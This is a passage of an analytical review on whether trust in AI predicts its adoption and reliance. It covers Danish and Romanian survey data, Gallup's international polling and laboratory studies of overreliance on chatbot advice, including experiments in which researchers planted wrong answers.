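Denmark and Romania are a useful pair for testing whether more trusting countries use AI more. Both have the same EU rules on data protection and AI, so those rules can't easily explain a difference in use. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the past three months, the highest share in the EU, compared with 17.8% of Romanians, the lowest. Yet their average trust in AI was similar, at 3.8 for Danes and 4.1 for Romanians on a seven-point scale.

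*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) takes its figures on use from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and its trust scores from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. It also uses Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, to see whether trust in institutions carries over to AI, and it doesn't seem to. Danes trusted AI no more than Romanians did, even though 67% of Danes tended to trust their parliament and 90% their legal system in spring 2026, compared with 25% and 45% of Romanians.

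Two countries are too few to test whether trust and use go together, because a correlation between two points that differ on both measures is always exactly 1 or −1. Lucau and colleagues therefore described the pattern without testing it. Denmark is also much richer than Romania, and that difference alone could outweigh any effect of trust. The comparison shows at most that two countries can differ very widely in use without differing as much in trust.

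### Skills, jobs and schools

Lucau and colleagues concluded that the gap in use fits better with differences in digital skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education. In a 2024 EU survey, 89% of Danes considered themselves skilled enough to use recent digital technologies in daily life, compared with 56% of Romanians. Romania's rate of private AI use was 43% of Denmark's (14.9% against 34.8%), but its rates for work (5.2% against 27.2%) and formal education (3.4% against 17.9%) were each 19% of Denmark's.

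Differences within each country also fit this explanation. Among people aged 25 to 64 with higher education, 42.7% of Romanians and 63.5% of Danes had used generative AI. Among those with low education, the figures were 2.6% and 26.6%. Generative AI has spread mainly among young and educated people in Romania, while in Denmark it has also reached many others.

But the work figures only show where the gap is largest. They don't explain it, because using AI at work is itself a form of use. A Romanian accountant who never uses AI at work may lack access or permission, or she may distrust it. The mix of jobs can't explain the whole gap either, because only 26.4% of Romanian non-manual workers used generative AI, about the same share as Danish manual workers (25.6%).

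The evidence on skills is mixed too. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, Danes and Romanians rated their own AI knowledge equally on average, and Romanians were more confident that they could use AI effectively. The gap among information technology professionals is even harder to explain by skills. Eurostat found that 80.4% of them in Denmark had used generative AI, but only 25.4% in Romania. The Romanian figure may be unreliable, since it is surprisingly low compared with the 42.7% for highly educated Romanians in general. If it is even roughly right, something other than digital skills is keeping many Romanians from using generative AI.

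### How Romania can come out ahead

Gillespie and colleagues asked about use as well as trust, and found that 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes used AI at least every few months. Their question covered AI tools in general, whereas Eurostat's covered only generative AI. Eurostat's sample represents the whole population, while Gillespie and colleagues used online panels, which in emerging economies contain too many young, urban and university-educated people. In their survey, 56% of Romanian respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of Danish respondents.

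A rough calculation from Eurostat's rates for people aged 25 to 64 shows how much education alone could matter. In a Romanian sample where 56% have higher education and the rest have medium education, about 29% would have used generative AI, well above the national 17.8%. The same calculation for Denmark, with 45% highly educated, gives 50%, close to the national figure. Education therefore narrows the gap but leaves Romania about 21 points behind.

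A younger sample would not close the gap between the two surveys. Even among highly educated Romanians aged 16 to 24, Eurostat found that 57.6% had used generative AI, compared with 62% in the online panel. Timing doesn't explain the panel's higher figure either, since its members answered between November 2024 and January 2025, when generative AI was less widespread. The rest of the difference probably comes from the panel's broader question and from the kind of person who takes part in online studies, as in the British survey that recruited through Prolific.

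The choice of measure decides whether this pair of countries supports the trust premise:

| Measure | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months (Eurostat) | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Use AI at least every few months (Gillespie and colleagues) | 57% | 62% |
| Trust in AI, from 1 to 7 (Gillespie and colleagues) | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| See robots and AI at work positively (Eurobarometer) | 86% | 55% |

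Danes trust AI slightly less than Romanians do, but use it far more by Eurostat's measure. By the online panel's measure, Romanians use it slightly more, as we would expect if trust predicts use. Answers to Eurobarometer's question about robots and AI at work also fit that pattern when used in place of trust, because Danes are more positive and use AI far more by Eurostat's measure.

Lucau and colleagues were right to prefer Eurostat's data on AI use, since only Eurostat's sample represents everyone. But the trust scores still come from the online panel. Gillespie and colleagues found that university-educated people trust AI more, so a sample of all Romanians might have averaged less than 4.1, and perhaps less than the Danes. It is fairer to compare the panel's trust scores with use among educated people. Generative AI had been used by 44.7% of highly educated Romanians aged 25 to 54 and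 66.7% of Danes in the same group. That 22-point gap is smaller than the national one, but still large given that the panels show no lower trust in Romania.

### The study of 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online, a little over 1,000 in each country, and in most countries matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, based on positive expectations of how it will work. They measured it by asking how willing people were to rely on a system's output and to share information with it.

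Each person was randomly assigned to answer about generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers choose staff, or AI in general. The Danish and Romanian trust scores therefore average answers about all four, and only about 250 people in each country answered about generative AI. A patient can trust her hospital's diagnostic software without being interested in a chatbot.

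Overall, 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The share was 52% for healthcare, 44% for generative AI and 42% for staffing decisions. More people agreed that AI systems give accurate and useful output (about 65%) than agreed that they are safe and ethically sound (52%). That difference helps explain how people can use AI without much trust in it.

Many employees relied on AI more than their stated trust would suggest. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. If 46% of these employees were willing to trust AI, at least 20% relied on unchecked output without being willing to trust it. People who use AI at work probably trust it more than average, so the true minimum may be lower. The answers don't show whether these employees skip checks every day or only when a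 deadline is close.

Across individual respondents, trust and use do correlate, at 0.48. Trust would then account for about 23% of the variation in use, roughly twice the share implied by the British figures. If the correlation pools respondents from different countries, part of it may come from differences between those countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Pooling such groups produces a positive correlation even if trust and use are unrelated within every country.

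Comparisons over time again seem to give less support to the idea that trust predicts use. In 17 countries that the researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that people became more aware of AI's limitations as they used it more.

### From confidence in rules to trust

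The study's best evidence for the trust premise concerns its first link, from rules to trust. Gillespie and colleagues built a structural model, a set of equations that estimates how strongly several attitudes are related to one another when the others are held constant. They grouped the possible sources of trust into four pathways, and Lucau and colleagues give the weight of each:

| Pathway | What it measures | Weight for trust in AI |
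|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that laws and safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | AI training, knowledge and skill in using AI | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 |

If the weights are standardised, as is usual in such models, each one gives the expected difference in trust, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that pathway. A standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average. If someone's knowledge was one standard deviation above average and their confidence in institutions was half a standard deviation below average, their predicted trust would be 0.11 − 0.31 = −0.20, slightly below average. By this estimate, a government that wants to raise trust should work on the governance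 of AI before paying for courses.

This result is better evidence than asking people whether laws would make them comfortable, as the Ada Lovelace Institute did in Britain. Here, people answered separate questions about safeguards and trust, and those who thought the safeguards were adequate trusted AI more.

The model shows only an association, and Gillespie and colleagues state that their statistical models "do not infer causality". Each person answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data would look much the same if trusting AI led people to judge its safeguards adequate. Generally optimistic people may rate both AI and its safeguards highly. The institutional pathway also includes confidence in the organisations that develop AI, which is close to trust in AI itself, so some of the 0.62 may come from measuring nearly the same attitude twice.

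People's belief in AI safeguards seems to depend only loosely on what the safeguards are. Most people in the study did not know of any AI laws or policies. Denmark and Romania have the same EU rules, but 47% of Romanians and 36% of Danes thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. National law and enforcement may differ, but an 11-point gap under largely the same law suggests that many people were answering from a general impression. A new law would have to change that impression before it could raise trust.

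The institutional pathway doesn't consistently explain the two countries' results either. Lucau and colleagues suggest that trust in AI depends more on how AI is governed than on trust in institutions generally. Romanians were more satisfied with the safeguards than Danes, which fits this suggestion because they also trusted AI slightly more. But only about 43% of Romanians had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with about 71% of Danes.

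The model's final outcome is acceptance, meaning how far people accept or approve of the use of AI. Trust correlates much more strongly with acceptance (0.70) than with use, but acceptance is another attitude. People can approve of a hospital's use of AI without changing anything they do themselves. Although the researchers call the four pathways routes to "trusted and sustained AI adoption", the model uses attitudes and trust to predict acceptance, not whether people use AI.

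### Worried countries and less worried users

In the largest recent international comparison, Gallup reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries worry a great deal (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

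The seven countries most worried about AI are the United States, the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. All are rich, and between 57% and 74% of the people there who know about AI feel worried about it. An average of 29% of people in these countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries (Antipov, 2026, *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*). Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

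Within the United States and Canada, people who use AI daily are less worried about it than other people. In the United States, 68% of daily users feel worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who have never used AI. In Canada the figures are 54%, 72% and 69%. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that using AI makes people worry, or that worried people use it just as readily. Daily users also trust AI's accuracy far more. In the United States, 45% of them trust it completely or to a large extent, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who use it less often and 8% of those who never do.

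Both patterns can hold because a country's average also reflects conditions that affect users and non-users alike. The Economics Observatory reports that richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI, possibly because the fear of losing jobs to it is more prominent there, while people in poorer countries may see it as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills. If so, living in a rich country makes people more worried about AI and also more likely to have a computer, a desk job and a use for a chatbot. A Canadian who uses AI every day can then be less worried than her neighbours but more worried than most people in a country where hardly anyone uses it. Not all rich countries are pessimistic, though. Singapore has the highest daily use in Gallup's survey, at 46%, yet 77% of people there who know about AI expect it to help their country.

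Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. The Danish and Romanian figures show how badly it can mislead. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 41% of Danes and 45% of Romanians were willing to trust AI. Combined with Eurostat's figures for use, those totals fit either of these two invented situations:

| Share who trust AI | Denmark (48% use it) | Romania (18% use it) |
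|---|---|---|
| First situation: users | 55% | 70% |
| First situation: non-users | 28% | 40% |
| Second situation: users | 35% | 35% |
| Second situation: non-users | 47% | 47% |

In the first situation, users trust AI far more than non-users in both countries, and trust may well be an important reason people adopt it. In the second, users trust it less than non-users do. The national totals in the two situations are the same to within a percentage point, so we can't use them to determine which situation is real. We would need surveys that record trust and use for the same person, and Lucau and colleagues found none for Romania.

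Even a careful international survey may describe different kinds of people in different countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup skips the questions on use and attitudes for anyone who has not heard of AI. In Malawi, only 12% of adults had heard of it, so the country's results on attitudes come from about 120 people, who are probably more educated and more often online than other Malawians. In Singapore, 96% had heard of AI, so the answers represent almost all adults.

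A country's overall mood also hides individuals' mixed feelings. In 32 countries, excitement and nervousness about AI are now nearly equal, and often the same people feel both, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). People in Asia and Latin America are more excited, while those in Europe and North America are more nervous. In 25 countries, people who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited, according to the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Among individuals, then, less experience with digital technology goes with more concern, which is the opposite of what the Western countries in Gallup's survey might suggest.

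Danish data on trust in particular tools and on individuals are more useful than either country's average. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, as Lucau and colleagues cite it, found that 32% of Danes trusted ChatGPT, the second-highest share among six countries, although 72% trusted the news in their country. Weekly use of the generative AI tools in that survey rose from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in summer 2025. The Digital Democracy Centre, a Danish research centre, found that private use rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while its index of trust in AI stayed at a low 0.41.

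In a Danish study of individuals, Agergaard and colleagues found no link between experience with generative AI and trust in it, whereas frequent users in the American and British surveys trusted AI considerably more. The Danes who recognised the tools' limits trusted their reliability less. Experience may make some people more confident in AI and teach others where it fails. These effects could cancel out on average, leaving no overall link even if using AI had changed many people's opinions of it.

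## Laboratory studies: trust ratings compared with dependence on automation and AI

Surveys mostly rely on people's own accounts of how often they use AI, and they seldom cover what people do with a particular answer. In a laboratory, researchers can ask people how much they trust a system and then record whether they follow its advice on each decision. These experiments test whether trust predicts reliance rather than adoption, because in most of them every participant is given the system and nobody can show distrust by choosing not to adopt it.

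### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

Suppose a doctor reviews 100 cases with an AI system. Her first diagnosis matches the system's in 70 cases, and she keeps those diagnoses. In the other 30, she switches to the system's diagnosis 9 times, so her agreement rate is 79%. A colleague who never looks at the system happens to make the same diagnosis as it does in 80 of the cases, so his agreement rate is 80% even though he doesn't rely on it.

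The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

The doctor's switch rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%, and her colleague's is zero. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) also splits disagreements by whether the AI was right. Suppose the AI was right in 18 of the doctor's 30 disagreements, and she switched in 6 of those and in 3 of the 12 where it was wrong. She accepted 25% of the wrong diagnoses, which is overreliance, and rejected 67% of the right ones, which is underreliance. The split matters most when researchers plant false answers, as Shaw and Nave did in their chatbot experiments.

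When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first puts the chance of a ceasefire at 40%, hears an adviser say 70% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 30, or one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who moves only from 69% to 72% after hearing 70% gets a weight of 3.

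### A weak link across people

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed experiments that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance from behaviour. The average correlation between the two across people was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If half of the participants trusted a system and half relied on it, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that 57.5% of those who trusted it relied on it, compared with 42.5% of those who didn't.

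The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but these extremes come from very small samples, of 18 and 6 people respectively. If the true correlation were 0.15, a sample of six could easily produce anything from about −0.75 to 0.86 by chance. The average is more stable. Patton gives it as 0.13 in her discussion, but the 25 correlations in her table average 0.15 unweighted and about 0.16 when larger samples get more weight. The average may be slightly too high, because one study published a significant correlation of 0.31 and left out a second, non-significant one.

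In a journal article on the same question, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) call the average correlation "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The correlations above come from the dissertation, and the article's may differ slightly.

Part of the weakness may come from averaging different kinds of reliance. A person can rely on a warning system's alarms by responding to them, or on its silence by assuming that all is well. Two papers in Patton's table report both kinds, and in all four of their comparisons, people who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to accept its silence and slightly less likely to obey its alarms. They may have believed that the system missed nothing but often gave false alarms. In other studies, though, more trusting people obeyed alarms or advice more, with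 correlations as high as 0.45, so a single trust score doesn't show which kind of reliance to expect.

People who trust a system more seem to watch it less. Patton found an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring, or −0.31 without one study in which participants had to click to see more information. She excluded that study because clicking and interpreting new information takes far more effort than a glance. Her reason is sensible, but the exclusion leaves only three correlations from two studies, one of 35 people and one of 6. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* combined three experiments and also found that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less.

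Trust can matter even when a person's decisions stay the same. Patton gives the example of an operator who distrusts a system but has to depend on it. The operator may keep checking the system and so neglect other work, while a more trusting colleague uses it the same way and has more attention left for other tasks.

### When the system improves

Trust and reliance change together when the system itself changes. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, making automation more reliable raised both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

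This is compatible with the weak correlation across people. Suppose an improvement raises everyone's trust by 10 points out of 100 and everyone's reliance by 5. The averages rise together, but the people who trust the system most are no more likely than before to rely on it most. Likewise, if AI improves and surveyed trust rises, reliance will probably rise too, though by less than one would expect from the survey.

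Patton also cites an experiment in which researchers changed only how reliable people believed the automation to be. Trust and reliance still moved in the same direction. This supports the trust premise better than a survey correlation does, because the researchers caused the change. But the experiment doesn't show whether trust changed people's reliance or whether their beliefs about reliability changed both. Overstating a system's reliability could also make people rely on it more, including when its answers are wrong.

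### Advisers people prefer

A stated preference for one kind of adviser over another, an attitude close to trust, can also fail to predict reliance. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events and offered them advice from different sources. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own first forecast and to how confident the adviser was.

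*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports later work in which people had to choose an adviser before they received any advice. They tended to choose human–algorithm hybrids when they could, so their preferences did predict whom they consulted. But they revised their forecasts similarly whichever source they chose, and having hybrids available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

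The lack of difference in the later experiments is only weak evidence that preference doesn't affect reliance. Participants had each picked the kind of advice they preferred, so someone who liked algorithms and someone who liked hybrids might well give their chosen advice equal weight. The earlier studies test this better. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that attitudes may matter more for adoption than for reliance. For example, a person may open the chatbot she likes best and then judge each answer by how plausible it seems.

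The later experiments also varied the price of advice. When advice had a small cost, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask. Greater trust in the adviser would not necessarily have brought the same improvement.

### Trust just before a decision

The best evidence for a strong link comes from Srinivasan and Thomason, who had each participant work through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. For each one, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answers were right, they rated their trust in the AI's help from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared each rating with what the person did on the next problem.

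The participants were 60 laypeople who answered science questions, half of them with an overconfident assistant, and 20 doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Trust correlated with the switch rate at 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

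These correlations are not comparable with Patton's average of 0.15, because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated a switch rate for all the decisions at each trust level and correlated those rates with the levels. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switch rate rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation across the eleven levels is then 1, but the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.26. If half of the relevant cases fell on each side of the trust threshold, the doctors' gaps in accepting wrong diagnoses and rejecting right ones would correspond to correlations of similar size, about 0.24 and 0.28.

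Even so, a gap between 8% and 26% is large for a doctor's patients. The timing is also better than in most studies, because people reported their trust before the decision it was meant to predict. They were asked about this assistant and this task, after everything they had seen so far. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which a general tendency to trust, measured as a personality trait, did not predict reliance. A national survey question about trust in "AI" is closer to that general tendency than to a rating of one assistant just before using it.

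The pooled correlations still combine people who may trust the assistant and switch often throughout with people who may switch more only after their trust has risen. Policies that aim to change trust depend on the second pattern, and the correlations can't show how common it is.

The trust ratings were still useful for deciding when the assistant should explain itself. In further experiments, the assistant gave reasons for its answer only when trust was below 5, and the share of correct advice that people rejected at those moments fell by 13 to 31%. When it gave reasons why it might be wrong only if trust was above 8, the share of wrong advice that people accepted at those moments fell by 10 to 23%. Giving such explanations every time worked less well. But the researchers could not accurately infer high or low trust from records of people's behaviour alone, which suggests that trust and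 reliance are not nearly the same thing.

### Trust measured afterwards

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a correlation of 0.425 across individuals between trust and use of an AI system's verdicts, far above the average in Patton's review. They gave 208 people eight claims to check, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Trust accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people used the verdicts.

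The study had three groups. One saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Within these groups, the paper reports correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and use of the verdict. The overall correlation could be positive while these are negative only if the groups' averages differed a great deal, and they hardly differed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives average trust scores between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. The groups used the AI's verdict in 52% to 58% of cases. The overall correlation therefore has to be close to those within the groups.

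The published figures therefore cannot all be right. The overall correlation is consistent with the study's regression results and with the researchers' description of them, so the error is probably in the group figures. These average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the documents, so the most likely explanation is that they describe use of the documents and were put in the wrong place. Reversed signs alone would not explain the discrepancy, because groups with correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 and such similar averages could not produce 0.425 overall. If the figures were misplaced, the study gives no reason to think that more trusting people in any group relied on the AI less.

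People with less trust were more likely to base their decisions on the documents (the correlation was −0.29), much as distrustful operators watch automation more closely. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People accepted the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they used the documents and 64% of the time when they did not.

The link between trust and use of the verdict may still be weaker than 0.425. Participants answered the trust questionnaire after all eight decisions, so those who had just accepted most of the verdicts had a reason to say they trusted the system. Several questions, such as whether people would feel comfortable acting on the system's information, also came close to asking about reliance. Sun therefore calls the scale a measure of "subjective reliance". The same caution applies to the link between trust and use in the 47-country survey,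 because its trust questions also asked about willingness to rely on AI.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, separated trust in an assistant's competence from emotional trust, or how comfortable people feel with it. They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a fictional flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Depending on the chatbot's style, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

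Only trust in competence predicted who followed the chatbot, with a standardised weight of 0.21 with the other measures held constant. That supports the idea that people rely on AI because they expect good answers rather than because they feel warmly towards it. But the evidence is weak. If there were no real link, chance would produce an apparent one at least this strong about 4 times in 100. The two kinds of trust were also closely correlated (about 0.77), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Yazan and colleagues also again measured trust after the decision.

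The same study found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot's competence less but followed it more. They may have thought they could tell which of its arguments were sound. This resembles the British finding that younger people use AI more but are also more likely to name distrust as a barrier. Neither the experts nor the chatbot had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether following the chatbot was a mistake.

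### When trust falls and reliance doesn't

The studies above mostly observe differences in trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) deliberately lowered trust and looked for a change in behaviour. They asked 26 NASA researchers to improve drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. For one task, participants used a chatbot that linked its answers to passages in the papers. For the other, they used the PaperTrail tool, which breaks each answer into separate claims and shows which claims the papers support and which relevant points the answer leaves out.

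Participants trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues detected no change in reliance. They measured reliance by counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's draft into the edited version, as a proportion of the text's length. They suggest that people kept the model's text because rewriting it was hard work.

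With only 26 people, the study would often miss a difference in editing smaller than about half a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that the effect was zero. Editing is also an indirect measure of reliance, because someone can check every sentence carefully and change little, or read carelessly and still rewrite the opening because they dislike its style. The experiment does show that trust can drop clearly without an equally clear drop in reliance, especially when the alternative is tiring.

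Workload could have the same effect in other settings. A busy operator may depend on automation she distrusts because she has no time to do the job herself. The few experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and reliance or monitoring give mixed results, according to Patton's review. In one, more work changed neither trust nor reliance, but people looked at the automation less. In another, people with more work trusted the automation less and monitored it less. People usually monitor automation more when they trust it less, but these participants may have been too busy to act on their doubts.

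Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. Patton found in her own experiments that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Suppose one analyst rates her trust in a system at 7 out of 10 and her own ability at 9, while another rates them at 5 and 3. The first trusts the system more, but the second has more reason to use it because he rates it above his own ability. A survey that measured only trust would wrongly suggest that the first analyst was more likely to use the system.

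In Patton's first experiment, people managed a simulated warehouse, and making the task harder did not increase their use of the automation or change their self-confidence. In later experiments, people looked for hostile ships. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels and depended on how demanding the task felt. Training that makes people better at a job could therefore reduce their reliance on AI without changing their trust in it.

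### Correcting for noisy measures

Random errors in measurement make any correlation look weaker than it is. Statisticians describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, which here means the share of its variation that is not random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, we can estimate the correlation without them:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

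Suppose the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of reliance, based on only a few decisions, has a reliability of 0.5. Correcting for this measurement noise raises the observed correlation from 0.15 to 0.15 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.24. Trust would then account for nearly 6% of the variation in reliance instead of about 2%. Both reliabilities are assumed, but the example shows that the link could be weak even if noise hid more than half of the variation that trust accounts for.

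Researchers can also reduce the noise by recording more decisions. If eight decisions per person give a reliability of 0.5, 32 similar decisions would give about 0.8, and the observed correlation in this example would rise from 0.15 to 0.19. Noise alone could explain the gap between 0.15 and the 0.425 that Warren and colleagues found only if both measures had a reliability of about 0.35, which is very poor for a questionnaire.

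Applying the same correction to the 0.425 correlation, which would raise it to 0.67, would be a mistake because the correction assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. People who rate their trust just after a task may base the rating on what they remember doing. Someone who accepted several verdicts because she was in a hurry may then report more trust than she felt at the time. Her hurry would raise both scores, and errors like this may already make the observed correlation too high.

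## When the chatbot is wrong: trust and the acceptance of false answers

Even when trust predicts reliance, the correlation doesn't show whether people rely on AI wisely, because those who follow it often may do so whether it is right or wrong. To test this, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and the surest way is to plant the errors themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments, preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. Their 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at short reasoning puzzles.

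Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

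The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The chatbot therefore added about 25 points when it was right and subtracted about 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's summary). These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, consulting it added about 46 points when it was right and subtracted about 27 when it was wrong.

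The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants who gave its wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answers the chatbot gave. The fall in the share of puzzles solved is better evidence of harm, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

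Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. Accuracy rose only from about 46% to 51% when we average across puzzles with right and wrong advice, so people were overconfident without the chatbot and somewhat more so with it. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not clearly less confident.

### Trust and following wrong answers

Participants also answered three questions about their trust in AI. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. If someone with average trust follows 80% of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation above average would follow about 93%, and someone one standard deviation below, about 53%.

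Those percentages would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between trust and a single decision, compared with an average of 0.15 between trust and reliance in Patton's review. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.4, because Shaw and Nave's statistical model allows for other differences between people and between puzzles, which tends to make odds ratios larger than raw percentages would suggest.

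In these experiments, surveyed trust predicted overreliance on the chatbot. But more trusting people also opened the chat more often, and in the second experiment they were more likely to follow its advice in general. Across all three experiments, their results depended more on whether the chatbot was right, with a larger gap between how well they did with a right chatbot and with a wrong one.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, but their scores were only slightly related to trust, so trust was not just a sign of weak reasoning. A more serious problem is that participants rated their trust after the puzzles, as in Warren and colleagues' study of fact-checking, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their ratings. Most participants never learned which answers were wrong, so they had no reason to regret relying on it.

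### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Scoring calibrated reliance takes two rates: the share of right advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that she accepts. When she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the two rates determine how many answers she gets right:

correct answers = right advice × share of it accepted + wrong advice × share of it rejected

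Suppose there are 100 such disagreements, and the AI is right in 70. Someone who accepts half of the advice at random gets 35 + 15 = 50 answers right. If she trusts the AI more and accepts 80% at random, she gets 56 + 6 = 62. If she instead accepts 80% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice, she gets 56 + 21 = 77, which is more than the 70 she would get by accepting everything.

| The AI is right in | Accept 50% at random | Accept 80% at random | Accept 80% of right and 30% of wrong advice |
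|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 disagreements | 50 correct | 62 correct | 77 correct |
| 30 of 100 disagreements | 50 correct | 38 correct | 73 correct |

Now take 100 disagreements in which the AI is right in only 30 and the user is right in the other 70. If the user accepts the AI's answers at random, raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 80% cuts the number of correct answers from 50 to 38. Extra trust that makes users accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, therefore helps if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements and does harm if it is right in fewer. Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones helps in both cases.

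An experiment on used-car prices shows why total accuracy doesn't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, with an explanation for each verdict. People who saw the fuller display followed more of the right advice (77%, compared with 68%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35%, compared with 44%).

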